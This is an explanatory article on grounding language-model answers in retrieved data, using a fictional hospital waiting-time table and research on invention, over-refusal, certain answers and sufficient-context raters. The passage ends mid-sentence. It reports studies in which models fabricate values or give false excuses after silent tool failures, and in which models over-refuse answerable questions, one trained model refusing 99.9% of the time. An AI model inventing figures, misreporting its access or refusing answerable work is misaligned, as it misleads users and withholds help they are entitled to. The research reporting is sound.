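# Keeping language models within retrieved data without making them refuse

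## What it means to answer from retrieved data

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. People use such models to answer questions, but a model on its own can draw only on what it learned in training. Many organisations need answers about things that no training set contains, such as last month's sales or a patient's latest test result. Their systems therefore search a collection of documents or a database first, then give the model the question and the search results. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The passages, table rows or tool results that reach the model with a question are the *retrieved material*, and *grounding* means basing the answer on that material.

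A model in such a system can err by stating something the material does not support or by declining a question the material does answer. Builders who try hard to reduce one error usually get more of the other.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a health authority has loaded its annual reports into such a system, and somebody asks how long patients waited at North hospital in 2024. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to its search service, describes how files are usually prepared before anyone asks a question. The service splits each file into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 400 tokens. It then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes in, the service turns it into an embedding too and looks for the chunks with the closest embeddings.

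The search ranks text by how close its meaning is to that of the question. For the question "When did we go to the moon?", the best match in OpenAI's example is a sentence about the first lunar landing, which scores 65% despite sharing no words with the question. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28%, but it would rank first in a collection with nothing better. By default, the search returns up to ten chunks.

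Next the application writes the prompt, which is the text the model will read. A teaching example in Aalto University's *Knowledge, Retrieval, and Evaluation* opens with the instruction "Answer only using the provided context", adds a line on what to do if the answer is missing, and then lists the question and the numbered chunks. The model's continuation of that text is the answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test built on questions about the video game Minecraft, uses a looser prompt that lets the model draw on the passages or its own knowledge and tells it to refuse only if neither contains the answer. The same question with the same passages can therefore call for a refusal under one prompt and an answer under the other, so anyone judging the answer needs to know which rule the builder chose.

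Database queries and calls to live services work the same way. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes five steps. The application sends the model the question and a list of available tools, the model requests one, the application runs the code, the application sends back the output, and the model writes the answer. If the question is about the weather in Paris, the model requests a weather lookup for Paris, receives a temperature of 25 degrees and reports it. The model has no direct access to the weather service or the database, so it writes a request and reads the result as it would read ten chunks from a search.

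### What the model brings with it

*Trained-in knowledge* is what the model learned in training, not from material supplied with the question. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and extends no further than the training data. Retrieved material does not change these parameters. *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains that documents in the prompt affect the model only through the calculations it performs while reading them.

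*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) uses the usual notation, in which a model without retrieval assigns a probability P(y | x) to an answer y, given a question x. With a retrieved document d, this becomes P(y | x, d). The document shifts the probabilities, which the model still computes with its trained parameters, but nothing in the formula confines y to what d contains.

A model's reliance on memory can be measured. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took 557 questions with known answers in Wikipedia and deleted from the search index every passage that could answer them. Searching what was left, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on at most 2% of the questions. It answered about 41% correctly from memory and got roughly half wrong. The scoring matched text strings, so it probably overstates the errors. Even when the search tool reported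 that it had found nothing reliable, the model abstained on fewer than 5%.

That habit fairly often gives correct answers about facts in an encyclopaedia. It is much less reliable for the waiting times in a hospital's internal report, which the model has probably never seen.

### A table with gaps in it

The difference between the two errors is easiest to see on a small case. The hospitals below are fictional, and so are the figures. A report gives the median wait for treatment in weeks (half the patients waited less than the median, half waited longer):

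| Hospital | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| South | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| East | 10 | | 8 |

A fourth hospital, West, does not appear in the table.

A user asks for West's median wait in 2024, and the model answers "about 10 weeks". This is *invention*, which means stating a value or fact as if the retrieved material supported it, when it neither appears there nor follows from it. The figure is hard to catch because it looks reasonable beside the others. The right reply is an *abstention*, a statement that the available information does not settle the question.

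Suppose another user asks how far North's wait fell between 2022 and 2024. The table doesn't list the change, but subtracting the 2024 wait of 9 weeks from the 2022 wait of 12 gives three weeks. A model that replies "the report does not state the change" commits an *over-refusal*, which means declining a question, or part of one, that it could answer from the retrieved material.

Misreading is a separate fault. A model that gives North's 2024 wait as 11 weeks was given the right figure but copied the one next to it. Researchers call both faults "hallucination", and many distinguish two kinds. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) follows the usage in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, often because the model misinterprets it or mixes up entities, while an extrinsic one adds content that nobody can verify against the source. *HalluLens* (2025) keeps both terms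 but uses "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data, so extrinsic hallucination rates from two papers may measure different things.

Extrinsic content can be true. According to the history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), research on automatic summaries decided early on that a statement counts as a hallucination if the input document does not support it, even if the statement is correct. The same standard applies here. If West's wait really was 10 weeks and the model happened to produce that figure, presenting it as the report's is still invention. A model that openly offers the figure as general knowledge has not invented anything in this sense, though it may have broken its instructions.

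A made-up answer can also contain retrieved text. Across the agents that Chandradevan and colleagues tested with an ordinary search tool, 65% of the made-up answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage that the search had returned. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be reporting East's 8 weeks as West's. A checker that only looks for the number would accept that answer, because the 8 is in the table even though the claim about West is not.

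### What an absence can mean

Retrieved material is nearly always a selection. Whoever compiled the report chose which hospitals to include, the search service split the report into chunks, and the search returned a few of them. A long table can be split across two chunks, with West's row in the one that was not returned. OpenAI's guide to file search says that a lower cap on results saves time and tokens but may reduce answer quality, and its retrieval guide adds that a strict minimum score may exclude useful chunks. A database query also selects data. For example, a filter for 2023 onwards drops the 2022 figures, and nothing in the result shows that they were left out.

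West may therefore be missing because the report leaves it out, the search didn't retrieve it, the report lists it under another name, or it opened last month, and the prompt looks the same in all these cases.

East's 2023 figure is a different case because the table has a cell for it, but the cell is blank. The Analysis Function's *Using symbols and shorthand* (2022), guidance for people who publish British government statistics, recommends separate markers for a figure that is confidential, one that is unreliable, a category in which a survey recorded nobody, data that is not available and data that does not apply. It advises against "NA" because some readers take it as "not applicable" and others as "not available". An unmarked blank is even more ambiguous. A model can reasonably estimate the missing wait as 9, halfway between 10 and 8, but if it reports 9 as East's recorded wait, it has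 invented a value.

Search tools usually return their best-ranked passages even when the index contains no answer, so, as Chandradevan and colleagues put it, a miss looks exactly like a hit. The passages may even be on topic. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error is and why it occurs is highly relevant but doesn't answer the question. They call material sufficient when it contains everything needed for a definite answer, which is a stricter standard than relevance.

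Tools can also fail without reporting an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, look up account balances, stock levels and similar values through tools that always returned something unusable. Under an ordinary operator's prompt, the model never made up a value or a false excuse when the tool's reply carried an error status. It did so in 45% of cases when the reply carried the status "ok" and a redacted value, and in 8% when the result was empty, such as a message that the query had run and returned no rows. The model coped well enough when something in its input marked the failure, but it was bad at working out for itself that "ok" was wrong.

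### Why models fill gaps

Training is part of the explanation. In the first stage, a model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of "West's median wait in 2024 was" is a number of weeks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that this stage produces errors even when the training data contains none. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it must either have seen the particular birthday often enough or guess. The same is true of one hospital's waiting time in one year. In the paper's simplified setting, if a fifth of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

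Later training reduces such errors, but developers choose and tune models by test scores, and most popular tests give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower any model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini (2025), which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

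Users may also push models towards made-up answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mixture of correct answers, made-up answers and refusals. Participants liked the correct answers best, but they preferred the made-up ones to refusals even though they rated them as less accurate. These were general-knowledge questions with nothing at stake, and a hospital manager planning next year's budget might well prefer a refusal. But a developer who trains on such satisfaction ratings will reward made-up answers over refusals.

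Retrieval can make a model answer wrongly more often. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a Google model now well out of date, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no material and 66.1% with insufficient material. They suspect that added text raises the model's confidence whether or not the text contains the answer.

### Why curing one error feeds the other

The table doesn't directly give the answer to the question about West or the one about North's fall. An instruction to report only figures that appear in the table stops the model from inventing a figure for West, but also stops it from doing the subtraction for North. If the model is instead told to work out whatever the figures suggest, it can answer the question about North, but it may also average three hospitals and call the result West's. The figures determine the answer for North but not for West, and a general instruction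 to be cautious or helpful doesn't help the model detect that difference.

Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Training can increase refusals even more. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search model that received a small fixed reward for refusing from the start of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) ended up refusing 99.9% of the time.

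The trade-off is avoidable in principle. Chandradevan and colleagues also tested a search tool that refused only on questions whose passages they had deleted. Averaged over two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, abstention on those questions rose from 24% to 84%, with no loss on the answerable questions because the tool never refused on them. This required knowing exactly which questions had missing passages. When a language model judged the passages instead, the tool refused at least once on 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in the two question sets, and on 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. The damage came from failing to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and most of the practical work lies in making that distinction.

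Abstaining is not automatically safe either, because a refusal also contains claims, and these can be false. Sethi and colleagues count it as dishonest when a model says it can't give a balance because it has no access to balances, when it had access and the tool returned unusable output. Other claims sound modest but may need more evidence than the model has. "The report does not cover West" is a claim about *coverage*, meaning which hospitals, years and details the material deals with and whether it is complete for them. A model can't know this from some of the rows; it needs to have been given the whole report and told that it is the whole report.

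Common prompts blur the distinction between the retrieved text and its source. The one from Aalto University tells the model to say that the documents do not contain enough information, although the model sees only chunks of them. *DeclineCraft* has the model say that the provided context does not contain the answer, which it can at least check. For West, the model can safely say that the retrieved rows give no figure. It needs some evidence that it has the complete table, such as a row count or a note listing the hospitals included, to say that the report gives none. It would need much more evidence to say that the region has no West hospital.

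## Which conclusions the data permits

Most questions people ask of data have more than one part, and the data may settle one part and leave another open. Suppose a manager at the health authority has the table for North, South and East and asks how far North's wait fell between 2022 and 2024, why it fell, and which hospital in the region now has the shortest wait. A model can calculate the fall from the table, but the table gives no reasons for it. The model can name the hospital with the shortest wait only if the table lists every hospital in the region. A model that treats all this as one question will either refuse a part it could answer or invent an answer to a part it can't, so it should first split the question up.

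*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which tests how faithfully models answer from short briefs about places, has rules for splitting answers into separate claims that can also be used on questions. Its example, "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", makes three claims, some of which may be right and others wrong. The rules separate a figure from any interpretation of it and split a list into its items, but they keep a statement about a mixture as one claim. Applied to the question "Did waits improve everywhere?", they give one comparison for each hospital, plus the question of what "everywhere" includes.

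### Five classes

Each part then belongs to one of five classes.

| Class | When it applies | Example from the hospital table |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The material contains the value for the right hospital, year and measure | North's median wait in 2024 (9 weeks) |
| Derivable | The answer follows from stated values by arithmetic, comparison or logic | North's fall from 2022 to 2024 (3 weeks) |
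| Only boundable | The material limits the answer to a range or a shortlist | The median wait in 2024 for all patients of the three hospitals together (8 to 14 weeks) |
| Matter of coverage | The answer depends on whether the material is complete | The hospital with the shortest wait in the region |
| Outside the data | The material has no bearing on the answer | The reason North's wait fell |

The median wait for all patients in 2024 was between 8 and 14 weeks. The three hospitals had medians of 9, 14 and 8 weeks, so in each one at least half the patients waited 8 weeks or more, and at least half waited 14 weeks or less. The same must hold for all the patients together. Averaging the three medians to get 10.3 weeks would not be reliable, because the hospitals probably treat different numbers of people and the table doesn't include those numbers.

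A small change in wording can determine whether answering a question requires a complete list. "Does East have the shortest wait in the region?" requires one, because an unlisted hospital might have a shorter wait. "Does North have the shortest wait in the region?" can be answered from a partial list. East's wait is 8 weeks and North's is 9, so the answer is no regardless of the wait at any other hospital. A model that declines both questions because the list may be incomplete refuses one it could answer.

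People who grade answers disagree about how much derivation to allow. *HalluGuard* (2025), which trains small models to detect unsupported claims, counts a claim as grounded only if information "explicitly present" in the document fully supports it. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates tests for AI judges, has its grader accept reasonable inferences from several statements even if no single sentence states them. North's three-week fall passes under the *RankJudge* rule. Under the *HalluGuard* rule, it passes only if the grader counts the difference between two stated figures as explicitly present. A builder who adopts the stricter wording without noticing this may penalise correct arithmetic.

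There is also no sharp line between derivation and interpretation. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) asked four commercial systems for a fictional company's revenue, using a report that gave "total revenue" as $847.2 million. One system copied the figure and another rounded it to "over $847 million". A third dropped the word "total", which assumes that the user meant total revenue. All of these answers count as supported, but they don't all need the same checking. Even inferring that an animal sat on the mat from "The cat sat on the mat" requires the further premise that cats are animals.

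Sarkar and colleagues argue that almost any inference can be described as resting on some unstated premise. A workable rule is to call a conclusion derivable when the only added premises are arithmetic, logic and word meanings that no user would dispute. The answer should state any other premise. "Is North doing well?" fails this test because the table contains no standard of doing well. The operator could supply one like the English standard, which NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data June 2026* (2026) gives as more than 92% of patients on the list having waited no more than 18 weeks. But North's median of 9 shows only that at least half its patients waited 9 weeks or less, so the share within 18 weeks could be anything from 50% to 100%. Even with a standard, the question is only boundable.

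### Certain answers

Database researchers studied the problem of blank cells long before language models existed. In *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases*, Imieliński and Lipski (1984) discuss a table of suppliers in which Smith, of London, supplies an unknown quantity of nails, and Jones, whose location is blank, supplies 40,000 nuts. They require a system that answers questions from such a table to be safe, meaning that it never yields an incorrect conclusion, which rules out invention. The system must also be complete, meaning that it yields every valid conclusion its query language can express, which rules out over-refusal.

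Their test treats a table with blanks as standing for every full table it might turn out to be. Put the question to each of those full tables and keep only the answers that come up every time. Researchers call these the *certain answers*. For a question Q and an incomplete table T,

certain(Q, T) = ⋂ Q(T′), over every full table T′ that T could stand for,

where ⋂ means keeping whatever all the results have in common. "Smith supplies nails" holds in every full table. "Smith supplies more than a thousand nails" holds in some and not in others, so the system shouldn't assert it. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) sets certain answers beside *possible answers*, which come up in at least one full table. When the two sets coincide, the gaps make no difference to the question. When they don't, the possible answers show how far the data narrows things down.

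The test's result depends on which full tables are allowed. For Imieliński and Lipski, a blank means that a value exists but nobody has recorded it, so the test would go wrong for a hospital that was closed that year and had no waiting time. Other information can rule out some full tables. In their timetable example, the teacher of the databases course is unknown, but the table marks the Monday and Thursday teacher as the same unknown person, so it is certain that one person teaches both classes. The open-world and closed-world assumptions determine whether the full tables may also contain extra rows, such as one for West. The choice between them matters most when the answer would be "no".

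Even with no language model involved, a single blank value can make ordinary database software miss a correct answer and return a false one. *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020) describes a bookshop with three orders and two payments. John has paid for the first order, and Mary has paid for an order whose number is blank. A query for customers who paid either for the second order or for some other order should return both people, since whatever Mary paid for was one or the other. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, returns only John. When the query is for customers without a paid order, SQL returns Mary, even though she has paid for one.

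SQL's designers chose speed over computing certain answers exactly. Console and colleagues explain that the time needed for exact computation probably grows, in general, faster than any polynomial in the size of the database. That rules out applying the test by brute force to a large database, but not to the few rows a model has been given. Applying the test only to lists can mislead, however. The data doesn't show which of the bookshop's three orders is unpaid, so the certain answer to "list the unpaid orders" is an empty list. But two payments can't cover three orders, so it is certain that at least one order is unpaid, and a model that reports the empty list as "no unpaid orders" is making a false claim.

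### Deductions from the hospital table

North's row has no blanks, so its three-week fall, 25% of the 2022 figure, doesn't depend on the missing value in East's row.

Many questions about East don't depend on the missing value either. East's wait was 2 weeks (20%) shorter in 2024 than in 2022. A model that refuses to make this comparison because the row is incomplete is over-refusing.

It is harder to see that East's wait must have fallen in at least one of the two intervals, 2022 to 2023 or 2023 to 2024, because neither change is known. If the 2023 figure was below 10, the wait fell in the first interval. If it was 10 or more, the wait fell in the second, since the 2024 figure was 8. Someone who checks each interval separately finds two unknowns and misses the conclusion, in the same way that SQL loses Mary's payment.

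The blank matters for other questions. Suppose the manager asks which of the three hospitals had the longest mean wait over the three years, taking the mean of the yearly medians. South's mean is (15 + 14 + 14) / 3 = 14.33 weeks and North's is 10.67. If x is East's missing figure, East's mean is (10 + x + 8) / 3, which exceeds South's only if x is above 25. A rise from 10 weeks to more than 25 and back to 8 would be strange, but the table doesn't rule it out, so South may not have had the longest mean wait.

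The model can conclude that South had the longest mean wait if the retrieved material sufficiently limits East's missing 2023 figure. For example, if the retrieved report says elsewhere that no hospital's median wait exceeded 20 weeks, East's mean could be at most 12.67, which is below South's. Without such a limit, the model can still say that South had the longest mean wait unless East's 2023 figure was above 25 weeks. That statement is true whatever the missing figure is, and it is far more useful than a refusal.

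A figure of 9 weeks for East in 2023 comes from *interpolation*, which means estimating a missing value from its neighbours. Like the subtraction for North, this is arithmetic on figures in the table, but the subtraction needs only the two figures, while the interpolation also assumes that East's wait changed evenly. A 2023 wait of 7 or 12 would fit the table just as well. The other rows provide a small check on the assumption. Interpolating North's 2023 wait gives 10.5 against a recorded 11, and interpolating South's gives 14.5 against a recorded 14. Both estimates are off by half a week, so 9 is only a fair guess for East.

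### Ranges and estimates

Economists have a well-developed theory of what to say when data narrows an answer without fixing it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) starts from worst-case bounds, the widest range of values consistent with the observed data, with no assumptions about the rest. It rejects the older view that researchers learn nothing useful unless the data and assumptions give an exact value.

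In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) explains what can be concluded when records are missing. Suppose a hospital has records for 80% of its patients, and 70% of those waited 18 weeks or less. That is 56% of all patients. Anywhere from none to all of the other 20% may also have waited 18 weeks or less, so the true share lies between 56% and 76%. Answering "70%" means assuming that having a record has nothing to do with how long a patient waited. Manski thinks that assumption is rarely believable outside an ideal experiment. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

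A range can be enough for a firm answer. NHS England gives the 92nd-percentile wait for March 2021 as "52+" weeks, because hospitals reported everyone who had waited more than a year in one group. The figure for March 2022 is 44.4 weeks. The exact fall is unknown from these figures, but it was more than 7.6 weeks.

People disagree about whether a system should ever go further and offer an estimate. One policy is never to do so, because an estimate rests on an assumption that the user may not share, and a user who copies "9" into a spreadsheet leaves the explanation behind. With language models, there may also be no method behind the estimate that anyone could state. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) tested five language models on filling gaps in tables and found that they did less well on private or specialised data, which suggests that they relied partly on knowledge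 from training. van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, adds that a model answering from incomplete text fills in what is missing and produces the answer in a single step, so there is no filled-in value to inspect.

The other policy is to give a labelled estimate and explain its method. Its supporters can point out that ranges are often too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose worst-case calculations for survey non-response in 1954 but later dismissed the results for that reason. Leaving a gap unfilled can also mislead. In June 2026, two English hospital trusts sent NHS England no data. The other trusts had 7.15 million cases waiting, and anyone who took that for the national total would have underestimated it. NHS England therefore gives a headline figure of 7.3 million, says that this includes estimates, and explains that they use each missing trust's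 latest figures. It also shows that one trust's 33,500 cases date from March 2026 and the other's 91,300 from June 2025.

The same release gives a median wait of 11.9 weeks, with a footnote explaining that it includes no estimate for the missing trusts. A system can follow this mixed practice by estimating where there is a simple method that a reader could repeat, and otherwise reporting what the data shows and what is missing. If the operator allows estimates, the model can offer 9 weeks for East as the midpoint between 2022 and 2024, provided that it also says the report gives no figure. No estimate is needed for South's mean wait. The user only has to accept that East's wait was no more than 25 weeks, which is much easier to believe than that it was exactly 9.

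### When the missing passage changes the meaning

The test of certain answers varies the contents of the blanks but not the meaning of the columns. Suppose that from 2024 North counts waits from the day a specialist accepts the referral instead of the day the family doctor sends it, and a note on another page of the report records the change. Subtracting 9 from 12 still gives 3, but North's patients may be waiting as long as before. If the search doesn't return the note, the model receives two figures under one heading, with no sign that they were measured differently.

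Real statistics include notes about changes in what is counted. NHS England stopped counting community services in its waiting list in February 2024, which removed about 36,000 cases that month, including some 4,400 that had waited over a year. A model that compared January with February without that note would report progress that came partly from the change in counting rules.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied the problem in commercial contracts, which often give ordinary words a special meaning and define them in one place. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list, the model answers wrongly if it has only the clause, but correctly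 if it also has the definition. Wu and Xiao ran three kinds of search over the contracts, each returning eight passages, and the relevant definition appeared in only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets.

The researchers put multiple-choice questions, with and without the definitions, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash. Besides the contracts, the questions covered online communities, a cryptocurrency exchange's manual, and an invented vocabulary whose meanings the researchers controlled. Both OpenAI models are good at following definitions they are given. On a separate set of questions that state a new meaning for a word, GPT-5.6 Terra applied that meaning in 95.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 99.8%, compared with 63.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

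Without definitions, common words with new meanings caused the most errors. In the invented vocabulary, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of questions wrong when a common word had a new meaning, 12.7% when the word was made up, and 4.2% when a word kept its usual meaning. Nothing about a common word like "Trademarks" indicates that its definition should be looked up, whereas a made-up word looks unfamiliar.

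Builders often hope to catch such errors by asking the model several times and distrusting answers that vary. Wu and Xiao tried this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 761 questions from the invented vocabulary. The model's first answer was wrong on 229 of them. On 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts, and a majority vote still left 142 wrong. They also measured how often a wrong answer showed more disagreement than a right one, where 50% is chance. The result was 56% for redefined common words and 46% for the model's stated confidence, so neither was useful for detecting errors. They didn't run the repeated-answer test on the contracts, but they did test Jev, a model built to report its own confidence, on them. Its score was a weak guide (64%) without an explanation of the term, but rose to 87% with one.

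van Buuren found a similar weakness in GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, by cutting away the passages it was answering from. On questions where the passage had settled the matter, accuracy without it fell to 5%, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the replies. A measure of how widely the answers were spread tracked the loss better, though it can't help when the model is consistently wrong. Asked what AFC stands for without the passage about American football, the model kept answering with the Asian football body.

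Supplying the source's definition helps more than asking the model to recall one. On the invented vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 70% correct to 97% with the source definition, but only to 71% with an explanation it wrote from its own knowledge. Contracts were harder. Without definitions, GPT-5.6 Terra got 320 of 1,500 questions wrong. Adding definitions corrected 163 of these but made 83 correct answers wrong. Some definitions refer to exhibits or clauses that the model still hasn't seen, and some of the questions were faulty. Models had drafted the questions and most of the answer keys. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, mostly ones that other models had disagreed about, and found that 14 were invalid or lacked support in the source. Removing those 14 barely changed the main results, but most of the keys remain unreviewed. The models had to pick an option, so the study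 can't show how often they would have abstained or searched for the definition.

A builder can fix this by having the system retrieve definitions along with the passages that use them. In a retrieval test on 1,200 contract questions, Wu and Xiao found that accuracy rose from 82.1% with the retrieved passages alone to 88.2% when the system also supplied the definition of every defined term it detected. For the hospital table, the builder would store the notes on how each hospital counts its waits alongside the rows, so that a search for North's figures returns both.

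## Checking whether the retrieved material is sufficient

Retrieving definitions along with the passages that use them helps, but a search can still miss the row or sentence that a question depends on. A system can check for this before the model writes anything. If the material is sufficient, the model answers. Otherwise, the system can search again, abstain or, where the operator allows it, let the model answer from its training and label the answer as such.

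### What "sufficient" means

The idea that Rashtchian and Juan illustrated with room 404 comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a longer study they co-wrote. The study defines a question Q and retrieved material C as having *sufficient context* if some answer A′ would be plausible for Q, given what C contains.

"Plausible" means the answer is of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. It doesn't have to be true. If the health authority misprinted North's 2024 wait, the row would still be sufficient for a question about that wait. The figures of 12 and 9 weeks are also sufficient for working out how much North's wait fell, even if the search missed a note saying that North now counts its waits differently.

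Search engines rank each passage by its own relevance, so the passages they return can all be relevant and still, taken together, lack information needed to answer the question. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, give an example from a test of assistants that store past conversations. A user asked how many days a camera's remote shutter release took to arrive. One record gave the order date, 5 February, and another gave the arrival date, 10 February. The search returned the order record and several other notes about photography but ranked the arrival record too low to include, and the assistant replied about selling an old tripod.

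Sufficiency also differs from *entailment*, the relation between a text and a statement that follows from it. An entailment test checks whether the text supports a particular answer, while a sufficiency test checks whether it supports any answer, so a system can run the sufficiency test before it has an answer. Material that entails an answer to the question is sufficient, but sufficient material may not entail the answer in an answer key. For example, if two people share a name, the passages may answer the question about one of them while the key is about the other.

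Joren and colleagues expect a model to combine facts over as many as four steps, but not to supply links missing from the text. For example, a text that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It would be sufficient if it added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

An ambiguous question has sufficient context if the material distinguishes the possible meanings and answers the question for each. For example, the context for "What sport does Mia play?" is sufficient when the passages describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. The text can also be ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text also mentions that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at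 the weekend, the researchers count it as sufficient, because it is then "almost certain" that Ali lives in France.

This standard is looser than the test of certain answers, which the conclusion would fail because a Texan on holiday could take the same train. The definition accepts conclusions that a sensible reader would draw, so a builder who needs a stricter standard has to say so in the check's instructions.

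### Automatic raters

To find out whether a model could apply the definition, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-and-passage pairs by hand. They chose hard cases, in which the passages often named the person or place in the question without answering it. Answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched 93% of the labels when its prompt included one worked example and 87% without one. With only 115 cases, the margin of error on the 93% is about plus or minus five points.

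The prompt has the model list the smaller questions that lead to the answer, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and answer them in turn before giving a label of 1 or 0. In the worked example, the question is when the publisher of a railway safety booklet ceased to exist. The passages identify the publisher as the British Railways Board and give its years of operation as 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1. For North's fall, the steps would be to find the 2022 and 2024 figures and subtract.

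Simpler methods did worse. Searching the text for the known correct answer matched the human labels in 81% of cases, and an entailment model did so in 83%, but both need the correct answer, which a live system doesn't have. FLAMe, a cheaper rating model, reached 88%. Because it can read only short texts, the researchers split the material into pieces of 1,600 tokens and called the whole sufficient if any one piece was. That rule will miss cases where the answer needs one figure from each of two pieces. The FLAMe prompt in the paper's appendix also defines the two labels the wrong way round, so it needs correcting before reuse.

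The 93% accuracy doesn't hold for every kind of question. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) tested the same kind of rater on eleven test sets, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found accuracies between 59% and 88%.

### What models did with insufficient material

Many standard test questions come with material that isn't sufficient to answer them. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate the material and found that 77.4% of FreshQA questions had sufficient context. FreshQA's creators picked its supporting web pages by hand. In HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions often need facts from several passages, the share was about 44%.

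The researchers then sorted the models' replies into right, wrong and abstaining. These are the results on the 115 hand-labelled cases, for models from 2024:

| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
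| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Even with sufficient material, the models got between 3% and 25% of the questions wrong, and no check on the material can prevent those errors. With insufficient material, they abstained only half to three-fifths of the time.

Newer models still answer when the retrieved material is insufficient, as Chandradevan and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 5.5 showed. Explicit instructions to abstain don't always prevent this in smaller models either. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told twelve open models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient material, and some refused as many as 29.7% of the questions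 with sufficient material.

### Right answers from insufficient material

Refusing whenever the rater labels the material insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues report that, on the three benchmarks, the leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient material, though their detailed results run from 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on FreshQA to 61% for GPT-4o on MuSiQue.

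Refusing every question with insufficient context would have cut GPT-4o's correct answers on MuSiQue from about 71% of all questions to 37%. The context was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly, which is 34% of the whole set.

Not all of these correct answers are worth keeping. Joren and colleagues read through examples and found several explanations for them. Some questions had a yes-or-no answer, so a guess had an even chance of being right. In other cases, the passages supplied part of a chain and the model filled in the rest from memory. For example, the passages listed the actresses in a film but not the television role that one of them was known for. Some questions required cross-checking lists of races and winners over many steps, and sometimes the rater was wrong. The researchers think memory accounts for most of the correct answers,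 though some remained after they removed the questions a model could answer without any material.

A system that must stay within its data over-refuses if it declines to answer because a rater made a mistake or could not follow a long but valid deduction. Lucky guesses still count as invention, as do remembered facts presented as if they came from the report. The prompt in these tests told the models to answer only from the search results, so many of the "right" answers broke that rule.

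How much a model can answer from memory also depends on the subject. Jain and Garimella found that GPT-4o could answer 69% of their HotpotQA questions with no material, but it can't have learned West's waiting time from Wikipedia. On the 115 hand-labelled cases, the models correctly answered only 8% to 23% of the questions with insufficient context. The case against a plain refusal rule is therefore strong for general knowledge and much weaker for a hospital's internal figures.

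### Setting a threshold

Joren and colleagues' remedy uses two clues, the rater's label and the model's confidence in its own answer. To measure confidence in open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model repeatedly judge whether those answers were right. For commercial models, where so many calls would cost too much, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

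A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several clues into a probability, combines the two:

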